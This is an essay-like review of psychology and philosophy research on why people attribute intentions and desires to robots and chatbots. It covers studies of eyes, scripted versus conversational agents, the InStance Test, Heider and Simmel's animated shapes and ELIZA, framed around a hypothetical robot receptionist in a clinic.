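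Förster and colleagues believe the interaction pulled him, somewhat against his will, into treating Deechee as a being with wants or emotions. This is one man's behaviour, and someone might correct a parrot in the same words. Still, he enforced a rule about which of them was entitled to say what, even though he seems to have thought of Deechee as a machine.

Cassell and Tartaro (2007), in *Intersubjectivity in human–agent interaction*, count an embodied conversational agent as successful if people respond to it as they do to other people, especially in things they do without thinking, such as nodding. They call this response intersubjectivity, a term they take from research on how infants come to understand their parents' motives and intentions.

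The researchers film pairs of people doing a task, such as giving directions round a university campus, and transcribe the speech and gestures. From these recordings they build a model that predicts when each behaviour will occur, and they program an agent to follow it. Then they watch people talk to the agent, sometimes with part of the model switched off for comparison. If the conversation looks wrong, they go back to the recordings to find out what they missed.

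In one experiment, a young man asked an animated blue robot on a screen for directions. The robot had a clanky jaw and its head moved jerkily, but when it finished speaking and looked at him, he nodded and smiled. A young woman talked to the same robot after the researchers had turned off its conversational feedback. Within an utterance or two, she stopped looking at it and stared at the map. Cassell and Tartaro offer these two people as an illustration, so the contrast is suggestive but doesn't show how large the effect is.

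In their experiments with Rea, the animated estate agent, extroverts trusted Rea more if it made small talk, while introverts trusted it equally either way. The researchers then had some people deal with Rea only by telephone. Callers found it more tedious when it kept strictly to business, but people who could see it found it more tedious when it chatted. Cassell and Tartaro suspect that Rea's words suggested an extrovert while its body language suggested an introvert. If so, people wanted Rea to behave like one consistent person.

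Cassell and Tartaro designed this benchmark to improve agents and to test theories of human conversation. A clinic could use it to test whether patients treat a robot as they would a human receptionist, but not whether the robot has the intentions they attribute to it.

### Sociable robots and suspicious offers

Jastrzab, Chaudhury and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond human-likeness*, looked for signs of social expectation in the brain. They scanned 42 men playing rock-paper-scissors against four opponents: a woman, a humanoid robot, a machine-like robot whose only human feature was its expressive eyes, and a computer. The men met their opponents beforehand and were told that the games were live, though six later said they had doubted it. In fact, the researchers had recorded all the videos in advance and fixed the results so that each man won ten rounds and lost ten against every opponent.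 During play the screen looked the same in all four conditions, so differences in brain activity should reflect what the men believed or remembered about their opponents.

Jastrzab and colleagues ranked the opponents by human likeness, from the computer through the machine-like robot and the humanoid to the woman. As they had predicted, activity tended to rise along this ranking in several brain regions associated with mentalizing and in a nearby region that responds to social interaction. But the machine-like robot tended to produce slightly more activity than the humanoid. The men had also rated the machine-like robot as more fun and more competitive, and it sometimes pouted and slammed its forklift on the table when it lost. The researchers therefore tried swapping the two robots, and this "socialness" order fitted the brain activity slightly better.

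The result suggests that how sociable a robot seems may matter at least as much as how human it looks, but the evidence for this is weak. The researchers chose the second order after seeing the ratings. Activity in these regions did not differ significantly when the two robots were compared directly during play, and most of the overall effect came from the woman. Average activity was also close to or below its resting level, which the researchers had not expected. They call for a new study to test the idea directly.

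A sociable robot creates expectations, and people may become suspicious when it violates them. If a vending machine gives out two snacks instead of one, the user will probably think it has malfunctioned. If a stranger offers her money along with a free snack, she may wonder about his motives. Psychologists use the term "phantom costs" for the hidden risks and motives that people imagine in such cases.

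Lebrun, Bartneck and Vonasch (2026), in *The Role of Agent's Anthropomorphism in Shaping Phantom Costs*, tested whether robots arouse the same suspicion. They analysed answers from 664 Americans, who each read a story online about an agent calling out to offer a driver a parking spot. In one version, the agent also offered $10 to anyone who took the spot. A photograph above the story showed the agent, which was either one of five robots or a man, the roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro. The most humanlike robot was Geminoid, which was built to look like Ishiguro.

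On a seven-point scale, average suspicion rose from 3.10 without the money to 4.55 with it, and greater suspicion made participants less willing to park there. Across both offers, average suspicion was highest for the man, at 4.79, followed by Geminoid, at 4.08, and then the other four robots.

Lebrun and colleagues expected participants to be more suspicious of agents they saw as more humanlike, but overall found the opposite. Their measure of humanlikeness combined several impressions. Participants were less suspicious of agents that seemed friendly or intelligent, more suspicious of those that seemed creepy, and slightly more suspicious of those that seemed alive.

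The participants' explanations are more directly relevant to intentions. When a robot offered the $10, more people explained its behaviour by what it wanted, believed or intended, and fewer referred to its programming or a malfunction. Yet agents that offered money scored slightly lower for intentionality, at 4.14 compared with 4.44. The intentionality scale also measured whether the agent seemed rational and intelligent, so perhaps participants thought it had a hidden motive but was not acting very intelligently.

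The experiment used a brief story and a photograph, and people might react differently to a robot in the street. Still, it suggests that people hold robots to some of the norms they apply to each other, and may look for a motive when a robot breaks one. But a robot could make a strange offer because of a programming error rather than a motive.

### A practice can be widespread and mistaken

Villagers might leave food for their river every spring, complain to it when it floods, and ask a priest what has offended it. Their practice includes expectations, grievances and reasons, and it may have lasted for centuries, but the river has never intended anything. If patients' habits of speech were enough to give the receptionist intentions, the villagers' habits should be enough to give the river intentions too.

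Symons and Abumusab argue that users' opinions can't settle whether a chatbot is an agent. They note that developers make chatbots say "I", mention pasts they never had and pretend to have bodies, which encourages people to treat them as human. If being treated as an agent were enough to be one, a company could give its chatbot intentions by rewriting its greetings. People can also treat a chatbot as an agent without believing it is one. Symons and Abumusab quote a user who told a chatbot, "I know you are not real", and then sent it pictures of a family trip to Disneyland and thanked it.

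A defender of the social view can reply that the villagers maintain both sides of their arrangement with the river. Their complaints have no effect on when it floods, and the priest supplies its reasons. A human receptionist, by contrast, changes what she does in response to a patient's expectations. She notices that the patient keeps looking at the clock and tells her that the nurse is late. She can explain why the patient has to wait, and if she is wrong, she apologises and stops asking her to wait.

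Some embodied agents can do a little of this. Cassell's group found that people look up at a speaker when they haven't understood. The group built an agent that used this cue to decide whether to carry on or go back over its last point. An agent that nodded every five seconds might get people to nod back, but it wouldn't be keeping track of anything they expected. On this reply, whether an attribution is correct depends on whether the agent can detect an expectation, answer for its behaviour and correct itself, not on how people react to it.

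### Asking the receptionist why

Suppose the patient asks the robot receptionist why she should wait. Version A can do nothing except play its recording when somebody stands up, so it can't give her the clinic's reason, even if the clinic has a good one. If she expects an answer, she is the only one who does.

Version B replies that the nurse needs to explain her new tablets. The answer is suitable, but an LLM could have invented it. Symons and Abumusab warn that chatbots can offer reasons after the fact but arguably lack the internal architecture to reflect on them. An engineer could check the reason the same way as the goal, by changing the robot's records so that the nurse needs only a signature. If the robot still talks about tablets, its explanation doesn't come from those records.

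The patient can test the robot's stated reason herself by telling it that the pharmacist has already explained the tablets. If the robot checks with the nurse and then tells her she can go, the reason it gave was affecting what it did. If it thanks her but still asks her to wait, she should doubt that the tablets were the reason.

The patient might then ask why the nurse's timetable matters more than her bus. An LLM would probably discuss this at length, although Strasser and Wilby would expect the robot to have nothing to contribute, because the question is about ends. But unless the discussion could alter the robot's task, the robot couldn't act on the patient's argument even if she won. A temporary receptionist might not be able to change the clinic's rules either, but she could decide that this one was silly and let the patient slip out. Version B would come closer to that if its engineers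 allowed it to weigh the bus against the appointment and ask the nurse to telephone instead.

If the nurse never comes, the patient can reasonably expect the robot to admit the mistake and find someone to help. Punishing the robot would make little sense, and the patient should take any serious complaint to the clinic. This doesn't show that the robot had no intentions, since parents are responsible for what a toddler breaks even when the toddler meant to break it.

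The social view supports attributing intentions better than it supports attributing desires. A bored human receptionist may not care whether a patient stays, but if she has asked him to wait, she still owes him a reason. A robot that could answer for its request would likewise give the patient grounds for saying that it *meant* him to wait, but weaker grounds for saying that it wanted him to. Having a desire also cannot depend on taking part in a social practice, because a castaway wants water even if nobody is there to ask him why.

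## Experiments on what leads observers to attribute intentions

A patient who texts her son that the robot wants her to stay is probably using the description that comes naturally, without a theory of desire in mind. Something about the robot or about her prompts that description. Psychologists have tried to find out what, usually by changing one thing, such as whether a robot has eyes or who people think is controlling it, and checking whether people describe it differently.

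### What makes people see minds in things

In 2007, Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed that three factors lead people to anthropomorphise. *Seeing Minds in Others* (Martini, Gonzalez and Wiese, 2016) later built these factors into a wider framework for robots.

One factor is what people already know. They know a great deal about human beings and very little about robots, so when a robot reminds them of a person, they tend to reason about it as they would about a person. Another factor is effectance, the wish to understand and deal effectively with one's surroundings. People who expect to deal with an agent repeatedly are more likely to explain its behaviour by its intentions. A nurse who will work beside a robot every day, for example, needs an account of its behaviour more than a visitor who passes it once. Epley and his colleagues called the remaining factor sociality,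 the need for company. Lonely people explain the behaviour of non-human things in mental terms more readily than people whose social needs are met.

Two patients who meet the same receptionist on the same morning could describe it quite differently, because one may be lonelier or have a greater need to know when she can leave.

People also attribute different kinds of mind. Psychologists often distinguish agency, the capacity to do things such as plan ahead and exercise self-control, from experience, the capacity to feel. In *The Uncanny of Mind in a Machine*, Appel, Izydorczyk and colleagues gave people written descriptions of a new generation of robots and asked how eerie they found them. In one of their four online experiments, readers found robots with feelings the eeriest, followed by robots that could plan and control themselves, and then robots with no mind.

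Intentions belong with agency, since forming one involves deciding and planning. Desire is harder to classify as either agency or experience. "It wants to keep me here" may mean only that the robot is working towards that outcome, or it may also suggest that the robot would be disappointed if the speaker left. A participant who rates a robot high on agency and low on experience could accept the first meaning and reject the second, and most of the experiments below would not show which meaning the participant had in mind.

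### Measuring attributions with pictures of a robot

Researchers cannot directly observe someone attributing an intention, so they look for signs of it. *Intentional Mindset Toward Robots* (Schellen and Wykowska, 2019) describes several attempts. One team built mobile rubbish bins that rolled towards litter and then twisted and bowed. Children often put the litter in, and the team concluded that the children had attributed an intention to the bins. Another team had people play a game against a robot whose unexpected behaviour made it more likely to win, and took players' feelings of having been deceived as a sign that they thought the robot had intentions. A third asked people who had met a remote-controlled chair which of Dennett's stances they had taken.

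None of these is very satisfactory. A child can see what a bin is for without thinking that it wants anything, and people are poor judges of their own mental processes even when they know Dennett's terms.

The InStance Test was meant to be a better measure of whether people explain a robot's behaviour in mental or mechanical terms. For *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019) photographed the humanoid robot iCub in 34 scenes of three pictures each. Under each scene they put a mental explanation and a mechanical one, with a slider between them. In an example from Schellen and Wykowska, iCub receives three coins and looks at them. The mental explanation is that it thinks it deserves more, and the mechanical one is that it is counting. Participants move the slider towards the explanation they find more plausible, and the researchers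 convert its position to a score from 0 (completely mechanical) to 100 (completely mental).

The 106 Italian speakers who took the test scored 40.73 on average, with averages for individual scenes ranging from 10.07 to 78.16. Marchesi and colleagues concluded that people sometimes take the intentional stance towards the robot, partly because the overall average was significantly above zero. That standard was easy to meet, because the average could be zero only if everyone had pushed the slider all the way to the mechanical end in every scene.

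The 89 participants who were unfamiliar with robots tended to answer towards one end of the scale or the other. Of them, 62 favoured mechanical explanations overall and 27 favoured mental ones. They had all seen the same pictures, so the robot's appearance and behaviour can't explain why they differed.

The wording of the mechanical explanations is a weakness. For example, "iCub is counting" is supposed to be mechanical, but counting sounds like something a mind does. Before the study, 14 people with philosophy degrees rated draft sentences from 0 for totally mechanistic to 10 for totally mentalistic. The mental sentences averaged 8.2 and the mechanical ones 4.3, close to the middle of the scale. The researchers then rewrote 15 of the pairs, but a participant who chose a "mechanical" answer still had not necessarily rejected mental language.

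The main study had no human comparison, so the average also doesn't show that people attribute less to iCub than to a human, although Wykowska (2020) cites the test as evidence of this in *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition*. Marchesi and colleagues tried to make a human comparison, but participants found mechanical descriptions of a person so strange that the person began to seem robotic.

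Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, revised the questionnaire after giving it to 353 French speakers. They dropped two scenes that participants had found confusing, then used a statistical analysis to select 12 that measured something consistent. These fell into two groups of six. The scenes where iCub was with people had an average score of 50.78, and those where it was alone averaged 30.62. A further 135 people produced almost the same gap, 49.19 against 28.35. The original scores listed by Marchesi and colleagues also differ in this way, averaging about 50 for the 13 scenes with at least one person and about 35 for the other 21.

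Spatola and colleagues suggest that people fall back on a familiar way of making sense of an interaction because it is more complex than a solitary action. But the scenes with people also differ from those showing iCub alone in their story and in the two explanations offered. In one item, participants choose between saying that iCub lost its balance for a moment and saying that it was trying to cheat by looking at its opponent's cards. A robot can't cheat without an opponent, so scenes with people may allow more tempting mental explanations. To separate these possibilities, one would have to remove only the people and keep the explanations the same.

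The same study partially tests Epley's theory. People who disliked ambiguity gave slightly more mental explanations, as expected if they wanted a quick way to understand the robot. People who enjoyed difficult thinking also gave slightly more. The paper's introduction predicts that they would look for a more accurate, mechanical explanation instead, but its discussion presents the observed result as what the theory leads us to expect. Because the paper derives both predictions from the theory, this result gives the theory little support. The correlations were also all weak, at around 0.2.

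Test scores correlated at about 0.4 with how much agency participants attributed to iCub, but at no more than 0.22 with how much they attributed to two other robots, Nao and Pepper. The test may therefore measure people's impression of one robot as much as any general readiness to take the intentional stance. Choosing a mental explanation on the test also doesn't show that someone expects the robot to act rationally, a limitation Datteri identified in such questionnaires.

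### Faces and eyes

Jari Hietanen, Samuli Linnunsalo and Dennis Küster tested whether eyes make people attribute more of a mind to a robot. Dolan (2026) reports in *The presence of robot eyes affects perception of mind* that they used an image generator to make 48 realistic pictures of humanoid robots, with each robot shown in one version with eyes and one without. They asked 200 adults to each rate the robots in 24 pictures from one to nine on questions about agency and experience, such as whether the robot could act with self-control or feel fear.

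Participants gave robots with eyes higher ratings on both dimensions. Eyes raised the ratings more for robots with childlike proportions than for adult-looking ones. Robots with screens for faces also scored slightly higher than those with physical faces, perhaps because people associate screens with advanced computing.

In a second experiment, 100 other adults took an implicit association test, in which they sorted pictures and words as fast as they could. Researchers infer that someone associates eyes with planning if she is quicker when robots with eyes share a response with words like "planful" than when they share one with words like "mindless". Participants associated eyes with both agency and experience. Tampere University, where Linnunsalo works, says this suggests that eyes affect people at an early, preconscious stage. Even if so, someone could associate eyes with planning and still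 think that neither robot plans anything.

The robots in these pictures did nothing, and viewers could not tell whether their eyes worked, since a robot's eyes may be painted on and its camera may be in its chest. Linnunsalo told Dolan that the results might not extend to robots that move or speak.

Making a robot look more human doesn't always make people much more likely to attribute a mind to it. Martini and colleagues blended a picture of a mechanical-looking robot head into one of a humanoid head, in steps of 10 per cent, and then blended the humanoid into a photograph of a person. They asked 160 people to rate each face on five questions, including whether it looked as if it had a mind, whether it would feel pain if it fell over, and whether it liked to spend time with friends. Ratings barely changed between the mechanical robot and the humanoid, but they rose sharply once human features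 started to appear.

In the study of eyes, by contrast, adding eyes made a robot seem to have more of a mind even though it was still obviously a robot. Perhaps the results differ because all of Martini's pictures showed faces, and further refinements to a robotic face matter less than whether it has eyes at all. Martini and colleagues also cite earlier work with faces that ranged from puppet to human, in which people judged whether a face belonged to something alive more from its eyes than from its skin or nose. This suggests that a designer may do more to make a robot seem to have a mind by giving it eyes than by building an expensive imitation of a human head, unless the imitation looks like an actual person.

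### What the robot does

People attribute intentions even to things without faces. In 1944, Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel showed people simple moving shapes, such as a big triangle chasing a small one, and the viewers described the shapes as if they were characters with purposes.

Martini and colleagues cite findings that unpredictable agents seem to have more of a mind than predictable ones, and that people are more inclined to suspect a mind behind a bad outcome. People may search hardest for an explanation when something has surprised them, as the idea of effectance implies. A robot that breaks down in an odd way could then seem more purposeful than one that works. Dennett's account justifies attributing desires by the predictions this allows, so one might instead have expected people to do it most for agents they can predict.

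Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke (2017), in *Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior*, compared how people judge the same behaviour in a person and in a robot. They showed 90 Swedish-speaking students eight pictures of someone called Ellis in a kitchen. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Captions described the behaviour, for example that Ellis was mopping the floor, had made a fantastic cake, or was lying about having cooked the dinner. The students rated how intentional each behaviour was on a seven-point scale, and also rated how far Ellis controlled it and how plausible various causes of it were.

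The average rating for intentionality was 4.14 for the woman and 4.16 for the robot. Students thought the woman had somewhat more control over what she did (4.61 against 4.08). They found most of the possible causes about equally plausible for both, and the exceptions mainly concerned Ellis's goals and personality.

Students rated the woman's good behaviour as more intentional than the robot's, at 5.40 against 5.00. The paper contradicts itself about bad behaviour. According to its results section, students rated three of the four bad behaviours as less intentional in the robot, but according to its discussion, they rated them as more intentional. The other figures support the discussion. If the overall averages were almost equal and the woman scored higher for good behaviour, the robot must have scored higher for bad behaviour. Also, when Ellis burned the cake, students rated a conscious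 goal as a cause at 1.4 for the woman and 2.3 for the robot. Both ratings are low, and perhaps the woman's is lower because people who have burned cakes themselves are surer that a person did it by accident.

This study is weaker evidence than it seems about what leads people to attribute intentions, because the captions had already attributed them. Lying about having cooked dinner requires an intention to deceive, so a student who accepts the caption has accepted the intention, whoever Ellis is. Schellen and Wykowska make the related criticism that surveys using pictures and text capture how people think about a behaviour, not how they react to it. Wykowska reports that when other researchers gave participants stories with open endings, the participants attributed intentions to humans significantly more often than to robots or computers.

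In *Task sharing with the humanoid robot iCub* (Navare, Kompatsiari and colleagues, 2022), people and iCub took complementary roles in tracking and detecting targets. Participants were more likely to see the robot as intentional afterwards than before. Marchesi, Wykowska and two colleagues (2022) tested the effect of seeming to share an experience with iCub in three experiments with 119 people. People watched videos beside the robot while it reacted with humanlike emotions, and the researchers found that believing they had shared the experience made people more likely to take the intentional stance. However, Pisaneschi, Serio and colleagues (2026), in *A Mentalistic Interface for Probing Folk-Psychological Attribution to Non-Humanoid Robots*, point out that a remote operator partly controlled the robot. Some of the intentions participants noticed may have been the operator's.

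In *Attributing Intentionality to Artificial Agents*, Parenti, Marchesi and colleagues (2023) found that interacting with a robot may affect whether people attribute intentions to it more than how the robot behaves. Participants interacted with an animated robot on a screen, and the researchers measured attributions with the InStance Test. Scores rose after the interaction regardless of the robot's behavior, and they rose more than in an earlier study in which people had only watched. Other differences between the two groups could have contributed to the larger rise.

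If attributions rise whatever a robot does, the rise can't be a response to evidence in its behaviour. So if a before-and-after experiment finds an increase in mental explanations after an hour with a robot, that doesn't show that people have learned something about how it works. Behaviour may still sometimes matter, because Parenti and colleagues tested only a few kinds, and participants may not have noticed the difference between them.

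### Brain responses and gaze

People asked about robots may say whatever sounds sensible, so researchers have also measured brain activity. Chaminade and colleagues scanned participants while they played rock-paper-scissors against a human, a robot and a computer program. Wykowska reports that only the human opponent activated the brain areas associated with mentalizing. In later scans of people playing the same game, Jastrzab and colleagues found that brain activity rose gradually from the computer to the human opponent, though most of the increase occurred with the human.

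Rock-paper-scissors may be a poor test of the intentional stance. A player who chooses more or less at random gives an opponent very little to interpret, and knowing that she wants to win doesn't help predict whether she will play paper. People might respond differently to a robot that asked a question or tried to stop someone leaving.

People can respond differently to the same robot behaviour depending on what they believe causes it. Schellen and Wykowska describe a study in which people interacted with a robotic avatar. Brain areas linked to mentalizing were more active when participants thought a person was controlling the avatar than when they thought its actions were preprogrammed. In economic games, people who think they are playing a machine cooperate less readily and don't punish it for an unfair offer.

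Similar beliefs influence where people look. In a gaze-cueing experiment, a face on a screen looks left or right, and researchers measure how much this helps a participant spot a target on that side. Eva Wiese and colleagues found a larger effect for human faces than for robot faces. But the difference depended less on appearance than on whether participants thought a person or a program was controlling the eyes.

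In another experiment, Abdulaziz Abubshait and Wiese showed people pictures of human and robot faces that looked towards the target either 50 or 80 per cent of the time. Wykowska reports that the size of the effect depended on how often the face looked towards the target, not on whether it was human. People seem to have learned to use the gaze when it predicted where the target would be.

People can follow a robot's gaze without thinking that the robot wants anything, just as they can follow an arrow. Brain activity is also ambiguous evidence, because the area where Wiese's team found a difference, near the junction of the temporal and parietal lobes, is involved both in mentalizing and in redirecting attention.

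In some respects, the brain responds to robots much as it does to people. Wykowska describes a brain-scanning study in which areas that respond to human actions responded similarly to a robot's, as long as the robot didn't repeat the same action over many trials. Thellman and colleagues cite evidence that people watching a robot reach for something look at its apparent goal before its hand gets there. So people may see a robot's movement as directed at an outcome without attributing a mental state to the robot, just as a thermostat has a goal but perhaps no desire. People can't express this view on questionnaires that offer only a mental and a mechanical explanation.

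*Mental State Attribution to Robots* (Thellman, de Graaf and Ziemke, 2022) reviewed 155 empirical studies and found that what people say about robots often conflicts with what their own behaviour or brain activity suggests. It also found that people generally attribute mental states least to computers, more to robots and most to humans. How strongly people tended to attribute mental states to robots depended on their age and motivation, and on the robot's behaviour, appearance and identity.

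The conflict could arise because people talk about robots' intentions without meaning it and brain scans reveal this, or equally because the scanning experiments used robots too dull to seem intentional. Neither what people say nor brain scans reliably show what people believe.

### What the robot says about itself

*Large language models have divergent effects on self-perceptions of mind* (2024) reports that after participants saw an LLM's responses, they rated their own agency and experience more highly than they had before, but thought these qualities less uniquely human. This suggests that they had become more willing to attribute these qualities to non-humans, though it isn't a direct measure of what they attributed to the model. In a 2023 preprint, Jacobs, Pazhoohi and Kingstone reported that even brief exposure to ChatGPT made people attribute more of a mind to it, and that the effect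 depended on how prone a person was to anthropomorphise.

Neither result shows which feature of the model's output was responsible. It might have been fluent grammar, knowledge, politeness, or sentences about what the model believed and wanted. Testing the last of these would require varying how a system describes itself while keeping the rest of its behavior the same.

Pisaneschi and colleagues have built a platform for studying what leads observers to attribute intentions. A simulated wheeled robot that looks nothing like a person drives round a virtual bookshop or flat, and an LLM explains what the robot is doing in one of three styles. If the robot is asked to go to the shelf of books on wellness, the explanation in the mental style might be that it believes it knows the way. In the purpose-based style, the explanation is that the function of the movement is to bring the robot closer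 to its destination. The mechanical style gives coordinates and velocity commands.

The plan is to show people a recording of the robot, with or without one of these explanations, and compare the mental states they attribute to it. The recordings are taken from above the robot and from its own camera, in case seeing the world from the robot's position encourages people to credit it with a mind. So far, the paper contains only sample conversations and no data from participants.

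Researchers should use the same recording of the robot's behaviour for each style of explanation. The platform is supposed to hold that behaviour constant, but its software gives the chosen style to the LLM that also selects the robot's actions. If researchers ran the robot again for each style, it might act differently as well as talk differently.

The sample conversations show how easily an LLM produces talk of desires. When the robot is sent to the bed, it calls it a cosy spot where it can rest and recharge. When the user says the robot looks dirty and could do with a wash, it agrees and sets off for the sink. When told to go anywhere it likes, it picks the table and adds that it might be interesting to see what is on it. The robot is simulated, so it has nothing to wash, and its software stores no curiosity about tables. The software does store desires in the same technical sense as Max,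 but it turns each one directly into an intention if a suitable action is available, whereas Max scores its goals against one another.

Mechanical language can also be inaccurate. In the mechanical style, the robot reports that it is sending its wheels a forward speed of -1.56 and a sideways speed of -1.59, but these numbers are the coordinates of the wellness shelf. The LLM seems to have copied the destination into a technical-sounding sentence. A listener might take that sentence as an accurate description of what the machine was doing, when "I'm going to the wellness shelf" would have told her more.

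### Scripted robots and fluent ones

Most of these findings come from robots that could not hold a conversation. The InStance Test and the comparison of Ellis the woman with Ellis the robot use photographs, and the studies of eyes and blended faces used still images. In the rock-paper-scissors experiments, the robots did not explain their choices. The avatar and gaze experiments mainly tested what people believed about what they were looking at.

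It is hard to predict how the results would change if the robot talked as well as version B of the clinic's receptionist. Its eyes might matter less, because a patient who has chatted with it for ten minutes can judge it by the conversation, which is better evidence than its face. They might also matter more, if eye contact at the right moment makes its words seem sincere. The finding that people attribute more to robots than to computers could be particularly unreliable here. According to the 2022 review by Thellman and colleagues, socially interactive behaviour appears to alter the pattern, and a computer that converses fluently is more interactive than a robot that only moves its head.

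The average InStance score is probably out of date for the same reason. Most people who took the test in 2019 had no experience with robots, and the iCub in the pictures never explained what it was doing. If it had looked at the three coins and said, "I was hoping for five," presumably far fewer participants would have decided it was counting.

Results about people's beliefs seem more likely to carry over. A patient who thinks a nurse in the next room is speaking through the robot has good reason to hear intentions in what it says, however the speech is produced. As robots become more fluent, it gets harder to tell from the conversation whether a person is speaking through them.

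### Cues that a designer can add

Version A of the receptionist has no goal of keeping anyone in the waiting room. If a designer could add a cue to it without giving it that goal, the cue is no evidence that an agent has such a goal.

| Cue | Effect on observers | Could version A have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes | People rate agency and experience more highly | Yes, and they need not see anything |
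| Human features in the face | Ratings of mind rise sharply once the face starts to look like a person's | Yes |
| People in the scene | Mental explanations become more common, though the scenes differ in other ways | Yes |
| A belief that a person is in control | Brain areas linked to mentalizing become more active | Yes, somebody only has to say so |
| A period of interaction | Mental explanations become more common, in one study regardless of the robot's behaviour | Yes, if a simple exchange is enough |
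| A gaze that reliably indicates something useful | People make more use of the gaze | Only where someone has arranged the events in advance |
| Explanations in terms of beliefs and desires | Researchers have built a platform to test this but have not reported data from participants | Yes, as part of the recording |

Reliable gaze is the most interesting case. In the laboratory, a programmer decides where the target will appear, so he can make a picture look towards it 80 per cent of the time. The programmer of a waiting-room robot can't decide when the nurse will come in, so if the robot usually looks at the door just before she does, it must be detecting her footsteps or receiving a message from her. A patient who learns to follow the robot's gaze has therefore learned something about what it can do.

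The experiments above also did not vary the robot's ability to adapt to surprises while keeping its looks and words the same. This ability separates version B from version A. Version A could follow a patient's movements with its eyes, tell her that it longs for her to stay, and look like a film star, but it still could not change its approach if she turned out to be deaf.

Fluent conversation is harder to classify. A longer recording could not make version A converse fluently, because suitable replies depend on what the patient says. But version B could still talk just as fluently after engineers deleted its stored task, so its fluency depends on how it works but not on whether it has the goal.

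## Whether attribution is merely projection

When the patient texts her son that the robot receptionist wants her to stay, he may well reply that she is imagining it. People swear at printers and apologise to chairs, so her message might tell him something about his mother and nothing about the robot. His objection has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People attribute desires and intentions in response to cues, such as eyes, purposeful-looking movement and the words "I want".
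2. These cues also occur in things that have no mind.
3. So when people attribute a desire to something, this is no evidence that it has one.

Philosophers call this a debunking argument, because it uses the causes of a belief to undermine our reason for holding it. At most, it shows that the patient's message isn't evidence either way about whether the receptionist wants anything. It can't show that the receptionist wants nothing.

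The conclusion doesn't follow as it stands. A smoke alarm is evidence of fire even though burnt toast can set it off, because it is much more likely to sound when there is a fire. To support the conclusion, the son would have to show that the cues are about as likely to appear in something without a mind as in something with one.

### A bullying triangle and a typed psychiatrist

Freire and colleagues describe a proposal by Justin Barrett, who studies the psychology of religion, that may explain why people see minds too readily. Mistaking a wind-blown bush for a predator wastes a little time, but failing to recognise a real predator can be fatal, so evolution could have favoured people who often made the first mistake.

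In the classic demonstration, *An Experimental Study of Apparent Behavior*, Heider and Simmel (1944) showed students a film of about two and a half minutes in which a large triangle, a small triangle and a disc, all cut from cardboard, move around a rectangle with a side that opens like a door. They asked 34 students to write down what happened. All but one described the shapes as living beings, usually people, and 19 told a connected story. In one story, two men fight over a woman, who escapes with the weaker man while the other smashes up the room. The one exception wrote about corners and sides, but by the end she also called the large triangle "he".

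The researchers then told 36 other students to interpret the movements as the actions of people, and asked them what kind of person the large triangle was. Thirty-five used words such as "aggressive" or "bully", which is less striking given the instructions.

Presumably none of these students thought that cardboard could be angry. But the film is an odd example of projection, because the movements did have a purpose behind them. Heider and Simmel planned a fight and a chase, and filmed them by moving the cut-outs a short distance between exposures. *Attributing Social Meaning to Animated Shapes*, a later study with 66 participants, used 32 new animations that its researchers designed to depict social plots. A viewer who sees a chase has noticed something real about how the shapes move, and is mistaken only if she attributes the purpose to the triangle rather than to the filmmakers.

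Heider and Simmel also showed the film backwards to a third group, of 44 students. All but two still saw human actions, but their stories varied much more. In one, the large triangle was a prisoner whom the disc had come to kill. The researchers suspected that these students were projecting more than those who saw it forwards. So even in this experiment, what people attributed depended partly on what the shapes did. Heider and Simmel did not test whether the attributions were correct, since they wanted to know which movements produced them.

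ELIZA, the keyword-matching chatbot, is a better example for the son, because nobody had planned its side of the conversation in advance. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explained how it produced a reply:

1. The program scans the sentence for keywords and keeps the one with the highest rank.
2. It tries the templates that go with that keyword until one fits. "It seems that you hate me" fits a template that looks for "you" followed later by "me", which isolates the word "hate".
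3. It puts that word into a stock reply, "What makes you think I hate you".
4. If it finds no keyword, it makes a remark with no content or returns to something that the person said earlier.

Weizenbaum compared his program ELIZA to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days" but understands only "I am". Wishing to seem sympathetic, he asks how long the speaker has been very unhappy these days.

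In the conversation Weizenbaum published, a woman tells ELIZA that it is not very aggressive, but that she thinks it doesn't want her to notice. She is attributing a rather subtle desire to it. ELIZA asks what makes her think it is not very aggressive. It could produce this reply without any information about aggression or what she had noticed. The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) found several versions of this exchange and evidence that somebody tidied it up for publication, so it is better read as an illustration than as an exact record.

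Weizenbaum gave ELIZA the role of a psychiatrist because a psychiatrist can talk as if he knew almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist says "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes he has a purpose in asking. Weizenbaum observed that people talking to ELIZA supplied this purpose themselves.

Joseph Weizenbaum's secretary had watched him work on ELIZA, his conversational program, for months. When she tried it, she typed a few sentences and then asked him to leave the room. He later wrote that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". But her request is weak evidence of a delusion, because people also like to be alone when they write in a diary, and they don't think the diary understands them.

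The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that LLMs differ from ELIZA because the impression of talking to an agent survives long conversations with an LLM but soon fades with ELIZA. Freire and colleagues reply that an LLM's accuracy can decline over a long conversation, and that even if it didn't, better performance might only strengthen the illusion. They are right that a lasting impression proves little, since a good illusion would also last. It would be better evidence if an LLM kept passing tests that a system without the relevant desire, goal or intention would probably fail.

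### Agents that people build to give the cues

The son can strengthen his objection. Engineers gave the receptionist its eyes on purpose, whereas nobody built printers to seem annoyed. The receptionist's language model also learned to talk from text that people wrote. Freire and colleagues call the deliberate use of humanlike features "anthropomimesis", and propose the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind in fluent text, by analogy with seeing a face in a cloud.

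Companies can have a commercial reason to add these features. Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising*, report that LLM-based agents routinely use expressions such as "I think" and "I feel", and that such cues can increase engagement. If the cues also give users false beliefs, the users may be harmed while the company profits.

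A cue is good evidence only while it is hard to copy. Shopkeepers could trust a watermark on a banknote until forgers learned to make one. Capraro (2026) points out in *LLMorphism* that for most of history, almost nothing except human beings produced open-ended, meaningful language, so it made sense to infer a mind from fluent speech. Now that LLMs can produce it too, he argues, similar language does not imply similar thought processes.

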